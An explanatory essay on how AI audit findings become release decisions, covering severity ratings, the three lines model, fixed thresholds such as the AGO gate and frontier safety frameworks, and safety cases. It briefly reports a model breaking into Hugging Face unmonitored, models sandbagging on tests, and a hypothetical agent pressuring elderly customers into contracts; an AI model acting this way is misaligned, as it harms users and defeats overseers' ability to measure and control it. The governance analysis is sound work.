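# From audit findings to release decisions for AI systems: deploy, deploy with constraints, or do not deploy

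## What an audit finding and a release decision are, and who stands between them

Before an organisation puts an AI system in front of users, someone has to decide whether to deploy it, deploy it with constraints, or not deploy it. Much of the evidence for this release decision comes from tests and audits. An audit compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with criteria chosen beforehand. Its basic product is the finding, a recorded gap between the result of an audit or test and the criterion the system had to meet. Someone has to get from findings to a release decision whether the system is a bank's mortgage chatbot, a hospital's note-writing tool or a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability). A finding does not settle that decision, as an invented example shows.

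### One finding, from test to recheck

Suppose a telephone company has built a customer-service agent, a language model with access to billing records. One release criterion is that the agent must not give account data to anyone who has not passed the identity check. Testers run 2,000 scripted chats as customers who have not passed it. In six, the agent gives out a home address or payment details.

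Six leaks in 2,000 chats is a test result. It becomes a finding when a reviewer compares it with the criterion and records the gap. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, defines "finding" this way in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024). A company whose criterion allowed one leak in 100 chats would have no finding from the same result.

The reviewer then gives the finding a severity rating, a grade for how much harm it could lead to. *Govern*, part of the playbook that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes with its AI Risk Management Framework, describes the usual method, which is to estimate impact and likelihood, combine them (by multiplying, for example), and place the score on a scale such as red-amber-green. Say the telephone company scores both from 1 to 5. A leaked address could bring a violent former partner to someone's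 door, so impact gets a 4. Likelihood gets a 2, and the product, 8, falls in amber. A frequent leak of something trivial might score 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which also gives 8. The grade helps sort a long list of findings, but whoever decides on the release needs the separate impact and likelihood scores.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Engineers add a filter that blocks account data in any chat without a completed identity check, and the testers repeat their 2,000 chats. One leak gets through, an address that the agent had spelled out in words. The company expects 40,000 chats a month, about 2,000 of them with people who have not passed the check. If real chats resemble the scripted ones, the estimate has dropped from six leaks a month to one. That estimate is shaky because, with only one leak observed, a 95% confidence interval for the true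 rate extends to about 5.6 in 2,000, close to the rate measured before the filter was added.

The reviewer advises blocking the agent's access to billing records until the identity check succeeds, then testing again. But the head of customer operations has the authority to approve or refuse the release at the company's release gate, a point in development that the agent may not pass without a recorded decision. The redesign would take months, and the head of operations instead approves a three-month trial with a tenth of customers. At the estimated rate, the expected number of leaks over the whole trial is 0.3.

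The sign-off has conditions, and each condition needs someone responsible for it, a way to check it, and a set response if it is broken. Here the operations team is responsible for the limit on leaks, an engineer searches the transcripts every week, and the team switches the agent off at the first confirmed leak. After three months, the testers run a larger set of chats and the head of operations decides again.

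A recheck depends on records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose model risk committee approves the base model and training data for a mortgage assistant. Engineers then release the assistant to a subset of customers. Months later a customer complains that it steered them to an unsuitable loan, and the bank's reviewers need to know which version was live, with which settings, and who had approved any emergency fixes. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a tamper-evident log that keeps approvals, waivers and limits on scope next to the test results. Without a record like this, the telephone company could not show at its recheck that the filter had been on throughout.

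### Why the same finding can support different outcomes

The reviewer measured the agent against a criterion, and the head of operations accepted a risk. Auditors use different terms for these two acts. Under the IIA's definitions, the auditors' overall conclusion is about whether performance is satisfactory. The IIA separately defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of its objectives. Risk appetite is the responsibility of the organisation's leadership.

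The same leak finding can therefore lead to different decisions. A cinema chain whose accounts hold loyalty points and an email address might deploy the agent to everybody and record the leaks as an accepted risk. A charity that shelters people fleeing violence would refuse it at one leak in 2,000, and probably at one in a million. An agent with no findings can also deserve a refusal, because the criteria missed something or the agent does little good. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the playbook, warns that an AI system may be the wrong solution for a given task.

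NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Three roughly match the release outcomes. Accepting the risk means deploying with only the monitoring that every system gets. Mitigating it often means constrained deployment, a release limited by conditions on users, uses, functions, scale, time or monitoring. Avoiding it means not deploying. Transferring the risk, through insurance for instance, has no matching outcome because it moves the cost of a leak to someone else without changing the leak rate.

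In practice organisations use several variants of the three outcomes:

- A delay is a decision not to deploy yet. It needs a statement of what would have to change, or it can drift into a release that nobody decided on.
- Internal use only is a constrained deployment with staff as the users. It carries risks of its own: Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that developers' internal use of frontier models before release remains largely outside what external checks cover.
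- Limited access restricts the release to certain customers or settings. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system's clinical committee approves a note-drafting assistant for adult primary care only and expects clinicians to review every draft. Months later the patient safety office still finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups.
- Withdrawal reverses a release after the fact, and it works only while the developer controls the system. As Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes, nobody can take back a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

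### Evaluation, internal audit and external audit

The 2,000 scripted chats were an internal evaluation because the company tested its own product. Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In loose usage, it is any audit by people who belong to the organisation. In corporate governance, it is a specific function, organisationally independent of senior management, that reports to the board of directors on whether the company's risk management works. The telephone company's reviewer fits the loose meaning. To fit the strict one, the reviewer would have to report to the board and would probably spend more time on the process that found the leak than on the leak itself.

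In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) use the loose meaning and describe a dedicated team of employees who audit a product during its development. They value the access that employees have. External auditors often see only a model's outputs, not its training data or intermediate versions, but they are more distant from the company's interests.

The distinction between internal and external auditors can be unclear. Schuett counts METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an external auditor, though METR does not describe itself as an auditor. Under a competing definition, based on whether the two parties have a contract, METR would be an internal auditor. Companies can also hire an outside firm to staff the internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the British bank Monzo, which began with a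 fully outsourced function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. The useful facts for a reader of an audit report are who the auditor answers to and what the auditor could see.

### The three lines, the approver and the board

The three lines model is the standard description of these roles. The IIA (2020) published it as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" and updated it in September 2024. The table applies the model to the telephone company and adds a row for the approver, which has no separate place in the model.

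| Role | What it does about the leaks | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Product team (first line) | Builds and tests the agent, adds the filter, manages the risk day to day | Senior management |
| Risk, security and compliance staff (second line) | Challenge the severity rating and the estimate of residual risk | Senior management, sometimes also the board |
| Internal audit (third line) | Checks whether the testing, the rating and the approval can be trusted | The board |
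| Approver | Accepts or refuses the residual risk | Senior management or the board |
| Board of directors | Sets the risk appetite and oversees everyone above | Owners and other stakeholders |

The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a plain-language guide, counts risk staff as management, though they can look independent, especially where the chief risk officer reports to the board. Once they set limits or policy, they take part in management. According to the IIA, internal audit stays independent by making no management decisions. An internal auditor should therefore not approve releases. An auditor who does can no longer give the board an independent opinion of the release process, and the board would have to bring in a qualified outsider for that.

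Boards need the second opinion because most of their members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In the two reporting lines Schuett describes, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that figure. At the telephone company, the risk officer would report one expected leak a month, and the head of audit would add that the figure is based on a single observed leak.

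If management accepts more risk than the board's appetite allows, internal audit can escalate, which means passing the matter to a higher or more independent body because a trigger has been met. Under the profession's 2024 standards, as summarized by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the head of audit agrees with the board on how to document and communicate such cases. Escalation informs the board but does not stop the release. The head of audit typically also reports administratively to the chief executive (IIA, 2024), and so is not wholly insulated from management.

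### What earlier work left open

When Raji and colleagues wrote their paper, outsiders did most audits of AI systems, mostly after launch, when the systems had affected people. The paper proposes a five-stage audit before launch: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the company's declared principles and draw up a plan of repairs with the engineers. The paper applies the method to two invented clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in photo booths. The audit finds that the detector performs worse for under-represented groups, and the remedies include retraining it on more diverse data and leaving the feature off until a customer opts in. The company could go ahead once it met these conditions. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family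 and a missed case may leave a child dead, so that project might stall or end.

The same procedure thus leads to two outcomes, for fairly clear reasons, but the method lacks a rule for the cases in between. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must come if it works less well for some groups. They answer only that ethics could develop tolerable-risk thresholds like those of safety engineering. Their repair plan goes to "leadership" to inform the deployment decision, but they do not specify who in the leadership decides.

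NIST's framework, first published in 2023 and now under revision, includes making the release decision among the things an organisation should do. Its item MANAGE 1.1 reads "A determination is made" as to whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The entry for this item in NIST's playbook suggests weighing risks against benefits and documenting trade-offs, but it names neither a decision-maker nor a level of risk that rules out a release. A voluntary framework for every kind of organisation could hardly set one level for all of them. Other playbook entries leave each organisation to set its own risk tolerance and suggest that it document how it did so.

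Schuett turned to frontier developers, none of which seemed to have an internal audit function as of 2024. Schuett argues that the people who evaluate a model often also built it and, because a pause is expensive, have an incentive to conclude that the safeguards suffice. Schuett then imagines what internal auditors might have changed at OpenAI, which spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. They would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and reported any serious ones to the board, which might have ordered a new assessment and delayed the release by weeks or months. This sequence from finding to outcome is speculative, and it is unclear how serious a flaw must be to trigger it. The article expressly leaves internal auditors' day-to-day work to later research.

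Gomez and colleagues took up part of that work. They propose that auditors examine the model, the technical systems around it and the company's governance, including its release gates and escalation routes. A deployment without the required safety sign-off would be grounds for an unscheduled audit. They also warn against auditing governance alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Such an audit can establish that the right people made a release decision with the right information, but it still needs some prior view of how they should have decided.

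There are four competing views on how to decide whether to release a system. The first is that thresholds should be fixed before testing begins, so that a given result or capability triggers a set response, as in the frontier safety frameworks that developers publish. The second is that named executives should accept or reject a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The third is that the decision-maker should compare the expected harm of a release with its expected benefit, including the benefit lost if a useful system is held back. The fourth is that outside reviewers or regulators should have the power to block a release, because a company should not be the final judge of its own product.

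## The case for thresholds fixed before testing

The telephone company in the earlier example had a criterion for its agent but no rule for what should happen if the agent failed to meet it. The reviewer wanted to block access to billing records, the head of operations wanted a trial, and the head of operations had the authority. A threshold set before the first scripted chat would have removed that choice. For example, the company could have decided that the agent would not get access to billing records if it leaked account data even once.

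The main argument for fixing thresholds before testing is that nobody yet knows whether the system will meet them, so people can set them by asking how much harm they would tolerate. After testing, they know the score, the launch date and the money already spent, and it is tempting to conclude that the score is good enough. Schuett observes that evaluators have often built the model themselves and that a pause is expensive, which applies at least as much to an executive with a launch to announce. The executive can still seek an exception to a written rule, but has to do so openly and give a reason.

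A written rule also lets an auditor check the decision itself, by comparing it with what the rule required given the test results. If the head of operations decides on the day, the auditor can check only that the right person decided with the right information. Engineers also know months ahead what they have to build. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

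### Turning metrics into an outcome

Few organisations publish such a rule in enough detail for an outsider to apply it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) contains one that is detailed enough. The paper describes software that an IT consulting firm uses to decide whether a new version of a client's system may go live. These systems answer questions by retrieving passages from a company's documents and having a language model write a response from them.

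Testers assemble a set of cases, each with a question and, where possible, the expected answer or sources. For every case the software computes several metrics. Some are simple checks, such as whether the system used the right version of a document. Others are scores from a second language model, which acts as a judge of whether, for example, the retrieved passages support the answer. Each metric gives a pass or a fail, and the gate turns these into an outcome as follows:

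1. Before the run, the team sets each metric to "observe", "review" or "block". A failure on an observe metric goes into the report and has no other effect. A failure on a review metric sends the case to a person, and a failure on a block metric blocks the release.
2. A fixed list of critical failures overrides these settings. It includes leaks of personal data, forbidden phrases and missing source passages. A failure on the list blocks the release even if someone has set that metric to observe.
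3. If no metric returns a result for a case, the case is "not evaluable", which is neither a pass nor a fail.
4. The worst case decides the run, so one blocked case blocks the whole version.

In symbols, let $M(x)$ be the metric results for case $x$, $F(x)$ the failed ones among them, $\mu(m)$ the setting of metric $m$, and $C$ the list of critical failures. The outcome for one case is the first line that applies:

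$$
\operatorname{dec}(x)=\begin{cases}
\text{not evaluable} & \text{if } M(x)=\varnothing\\
\text{block} & \text{if some } m\in F(x)\text{ has }\mu(m)=\text{block or } m\in C\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if some } m\in F(x)\text{ has }\mu(m)=\text{review}\\
\text{promote} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For the whole set of cases $D$, again taking the first line that applies:

$$
\operatorname{dec}(D)=\begin{cases}
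\text{block} & \text{if any case is "block"}\\
\text{not evaluable} & \text{if every case is "not evaluable"}\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if any case is "manual review" or "not evaluable"}\\
\text{promote} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a run has 200 cases. In 197 of them every metric passes, and in the other three the answer fails a metric set to block, say by revealing a customer's address. A rule that averages the scores, with a 95% pass mark, releases the system because it scores 197/200, or 98.5%. The AGO gate blocks it, and would do so for even one such failure. The two rules disagree because averaging lets 197 good answers make up for three failures. Sampling error does not explain the disagreement, since the 95% interval for the true pass rate is about 95.7% to 99.5%, entirely above the pass mark, under AGO's default assumptions and with all 200 cases in one group.

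If 15 of the 200 cases return no results and the other 185 pass, the average over the available cases is 100%. The gate still sends the run to a person, because it never returns "promote" when evidence is missing. Zeloni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a judge that returns garbled output. The software does not record a score of zero, because nobody could later distinguish it from the score for a terrible answer.

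The formula does not include constrained deployment. Every outcome other than "promote" goes to a consultant, who decides what happens next, and only then can conditions be placed on a release. So even this very mechanical gate leaves the hard cases to a person, though it does prevent releases that go through because nobody checked.

AGO has a second gate, for whether a new version is worse than the old one. The software estimates each version's true pass rate, with the uncertainty that a small test set leaves, and computes the regression risk

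$$\rho = P(p_B < p_A - \delta \mid \text{data}).$$

$\rho$ is the probability that the new version's pass rate, $p_B$, falls short of the old version's, $p_A$, by more than $\delta$, which is three percentage points by default. The gate sends the new version to a person for review when $\rho$ reaches 0.5 and blocks it at 0.8. For example, if the old version passed 190 of 200 cases and the new one passes 186, $\rho$ is about 0.34 and the gate promotes the new version. If it passes 183, $\rho$ is about 0.57 and a person reviews it. If it passes 178, $\rho$ is about 0.86 and the gate blocks it. A low $\rho$ cannot override a blocked case.

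In simulations where the new version was worse, this second gate still promoted it 22 to 35% of the time, compared with 29 to 42% for a naive gate. The judge model can also be unreliable. On a public benchmark, a cheap judge returned perfectly formatted scores that were barely better than chance. Given one answer that the sources supported and one that they did not, it would rank the pair correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for a stronger model. AGO therefore keeps judge scores out of block mode until consultants have compared the judge with human labels from the client's own field, and they must repeat the comparison if the judge model changes.

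### A threshold for human understanding

The result that triggers a response can be qualitative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that the people who approve this work no longer understand it. They propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of research or code and question the people responsible, who must explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but does not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can.

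If the team fails, it pauses development of that piece of work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. If the auditors cannot assess the team's understanding, which corresponds to AGO's "not evaluable", dependent releases go on hold. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authorisation to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal against a finding, which is useful because the grade is partly a matter of opinion.

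Bodkin and colleagues also distinguish a metric from a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, but neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger a limit. Comprehension audits would supply a trigger, but they are still only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI with such a gate. It is therefore hard to say how often teams would fail, or whether a company would stop a major release if a team did.

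### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

Frontier developers began writing thresholds into policy in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, defined AI Safety Levels modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. Each level required its own security and deployment safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if its models needed safeguards it did not have ready.

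Anthropic first applied Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed this threshold. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

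This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can produce safeguards that a company would otherwise have put off. But that same month, shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. The change may have been reasonable in itself, but Anthropic made it knowing that it would soon need to meet the standard, which is what fixing rules in advance is meant to prevent.

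### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three categories of capability. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

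| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
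| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A High rating requires OpenAI to tighten security and, for the biological and cyber categories, to have safeguards against misuse in place before external release. A Critical rating extends these requirements to development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet worked out the Critical safeguards when it published the second version of the framework, which requires it to halt further development until it has.

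The decision process starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

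For a model over the threshold, staff also write a safeguards report covering how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections. It aims for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Because it cannot refuse deployment outright, a decision not to deploy is in practice a decision to delay release.

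OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The same person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides on them.

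A threshold in this arrangement constrains the release decision much less than one in the AGO gate. When a model crosses it, OpenAI must argue that its safeguards are good enough, and a person then judges the argument. That may be unavoidable for risks this hard to measure, but it weakens the claim that the rule is hard to bend. The people the rule is meant to restrain can also change it, and only the board can overrule them.

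In 2026, Astra became the first model to meet the Critical level, in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September). OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had fixed the threshold in advance but not the response, and it drew up stricter security requirements while Astra was already in development. It paused the Astra work that fell short of them and let some of the rest continue.

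In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, citing early evidence about Astra and an incident in which another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press described this as a rewrite, for example in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early December the new version had apparently not appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes a framework for its new practices as still in progress, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still has assessments at the High and Critical levels. On 18 November OpenAI published an account of its current practice. Models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use them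 outside research, and another before public release, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports. These reviews are a release gate at each stage, but they do not replace the 2025 thresholds.

There is also a dispute about who runs the process. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

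### Objections to fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds create cliff effects. With a 95% pass mark, a system that passes 190 of 200 cases is released and one that passes 189 is not, although 200 cases are too few to show a real difference between them. A more serious problem is that a system below a risk threshold may get little monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

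Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rule may have more than two responses and can specify what to do in case of doubt. AGO has a band for human review between "promote" and "block". Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Similarly, under OpenAI's new monitoring, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Defaulting to caution moves the cutoff to a safer point but causes more false alarms. It also helps only when someone has a doubt to begin with, and OpenAI seems not to have had one about that model before the Hugging Face incident.

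**Tuning to the metric.** People who know the pass mark will work towards it, and some ways of reaching it do nothing for safety. The worst-case rule in AGO, for example, lets a team improve its chance of passing by testing fewer cases. A system that leaks data in 1.5% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 cases without a leak, but a 64% chance of getting through 30. This is a realistic worry because the test sets that Zeloni and colleagues describe range from tens of cases to a few hundred.

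The remedy is to fix the test as well as the pass mark. AGO stores a snapshot of the cases and settings behind every decision, so that a later reviewer can see if a test set has shrunk. In their own benchmark study, Zeloni and colleagues froze the judge's instructions before scoring any test answers. OpenAI uses its deeper investigations to check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. Because a model might itself underperform during a test, known as sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to test in a way that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

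These remedies work better the closer the metric is to the harm. If the telephone company's engineers tune their agent to stop leaking addresses in realistic chats, they are doing what the company wants. A test of whether a model can answer virology questions is much further from the harm, and a developer could improve the score without making an attack any less likely. The objection is therefore much stronger for frontier models than for most business systems. It cannot go away entirely, because engineers who know the threshold they are building towards can also tune the system to it.

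**Vague thresholds.** OpenAI's High level for self-improvement depends on a comparison with a "highly performant mid-career research engineer", and the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two honest people could apply these phrases to the same evidence and disagree. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, credits OpenAI with a more sensible structure and with addressing the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

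Precise thresholds also have drawbacks. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher, surveyed about limits on automated AI research, who said "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people actually fear. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement illustrates this. One of its two indicators is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is quite exact, but by the time anyone could confirm it, the acceleration would have been under way for months. The other indicator, a superhuman research agent, might give earlier warning but is much harder to define precisely.

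OpenAI's compromise is to describe the threshold in words and attach indicative numerical thresholds to the tests. That seems sensible for decisions inside the company, but it is less satisfactory for outsiders because the framework omits the numbers. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions, so readers can judge whether the reasoning is plausible. To check whether OpenAI followed its own rule, they would also need the numerical thresholds as they stood before the tests.

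A threshold can only catch a harm that somebody thought of and decided to include. The three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow or diffuse harms fail that test almost by definition. The first version of the framework had a category for persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and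 pointed to the old Critical level.

The usual reply is that lists can change. OpenAI reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and keeps a second list of capabilities that it is studying but has not set thresholds for, such as the ability to undermine safeguards. OpenAI's handling of persuasion gives this reply some support. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". The subject came back within about a year, but in this separate document, and the Preparedness Framework stayed as it was.

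An annual review helps little with a harm found the week before a launch. The telephone company might discover that its agent, which has never leaked an address, talks elderly customers into contracts they do not need. No leak threshold would catch that. Somebody has to be able to stop the release for a reason the thresholds don't cover, using the kind of judgment that thresholds were meant to replace.

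## The case for a written safety argument judged by named executives

The telephone company had set no threshold for its agent talking elderly customers into contracts they do not need, because nobody had thought of that harm before testing. Supporters of safety cases would require the developers to argue in writing that the agent is safe enough for the planned release, and would hold a named executive accountable for accepting the argument. A sceptical executive could then object that the argument leaves out sales, even though no test of the agent's sales behaviour exists.

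This approach is most attractive when a system is so new that nobody can say in advance which test will matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. A written argument might have helped where a stricter pass mark on the old evaluations would not, but only if a reader had asked for evidence about long runs, and possibly nobody would have.

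Anthropic began moving toward written safety arguments in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

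A written argument also makes executives more accountable. If a system passes its thresholds and then does harm, the executive who released it can cite the score in their defense. An executive who accepts a written argument accepts its assumptions too, and an investigator can later see which assumptions failed and whether anyone had reason to doubt them at the time.

### How a safety case is built

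The definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires an argument that stands up to challenge and covers only a particular setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and use that the case covers, and the objectives specify what would count as safe enough.

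The authors of a safety case usually start from one broad claim and split it into narrower ones, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. They also write down their assumptions, the things that the argument needs but the evidence does not show. Suppose the telephone company's developers claim that a three-month trial with a tenth of customers is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. Their case might look like this:

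| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hardly ever gives account data to people who have not passed the identity check | One leak in 2,000 scripted chats with the filter on | Real people behave like the scripted ones |
| The company would notice a leak within a week | An engineer searches the transcripts weekly | The search picks up addresses spelled out in words |
| The agent does not sell people contracts they do not need | None | Customers understand what they are agreeing to |

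The head of operations has to find the poorly supported claims. The second claim can be fixed quickly by planting spelled-out addresses in old transcripts and checking that the search finds them. The third has no evidence. Testing the agent with older customers would take weeks, so the head of operations lets the agent describe contracts but requires a member of staff to complete every sale. The case no longer depends on how well the agent sells, but it now depends on staff checking properly.

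The first claim is harder to defend. None of the scripted customers tried to trick the agent, so the expected 0.3 leaks over the trial is an estimate for ordinary chats only. A violent former partner who learns that the agent will spell out an address can exploit this deliberately. Blocking access to billing records would solve the problem, but if the agent is useless without them and nobody can show that it withstands deliberate trickery, the head of operations should refuse the release.

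Rough numbers show why the weakest claim deserves most of the attention. Let $d_i$ be the reader's probability that claim $i$ is false. Since the case needs every claim,

$$P(\text{at least one claim is false}) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n .$$

If the doubts about the three claims are 10%, 2% and 30%, they add up to a bound of 42%. Perfect evidence for the second claim would lower the bound only to 40%, but a condition on sales that cut the third doubt to 3% would lower it to 15%. These figures are guesses, as they would be in most real cases, but a long list of well-supported claims cannot make up for a missing one.

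### Anthropic's Risk Reports and who approves them

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model over a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect that day, replaced this rule with a system built around Risk Reports. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps that system.

A Risk Report sets out the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about what its models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, and the residual risk for each threat and overall. It must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured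 way.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and not with each release. Each one covers all publicly deployed models on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model in two situations:

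- It publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The sign-off on a Risk Report goes as follows:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
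2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the feedback. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

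The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

Anthropic must get an external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Trust can also demand a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. It received both powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may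 arrive more than a month after the executives decided. Anthropic says it may later require the review to finish before the board and the Trust see the report.

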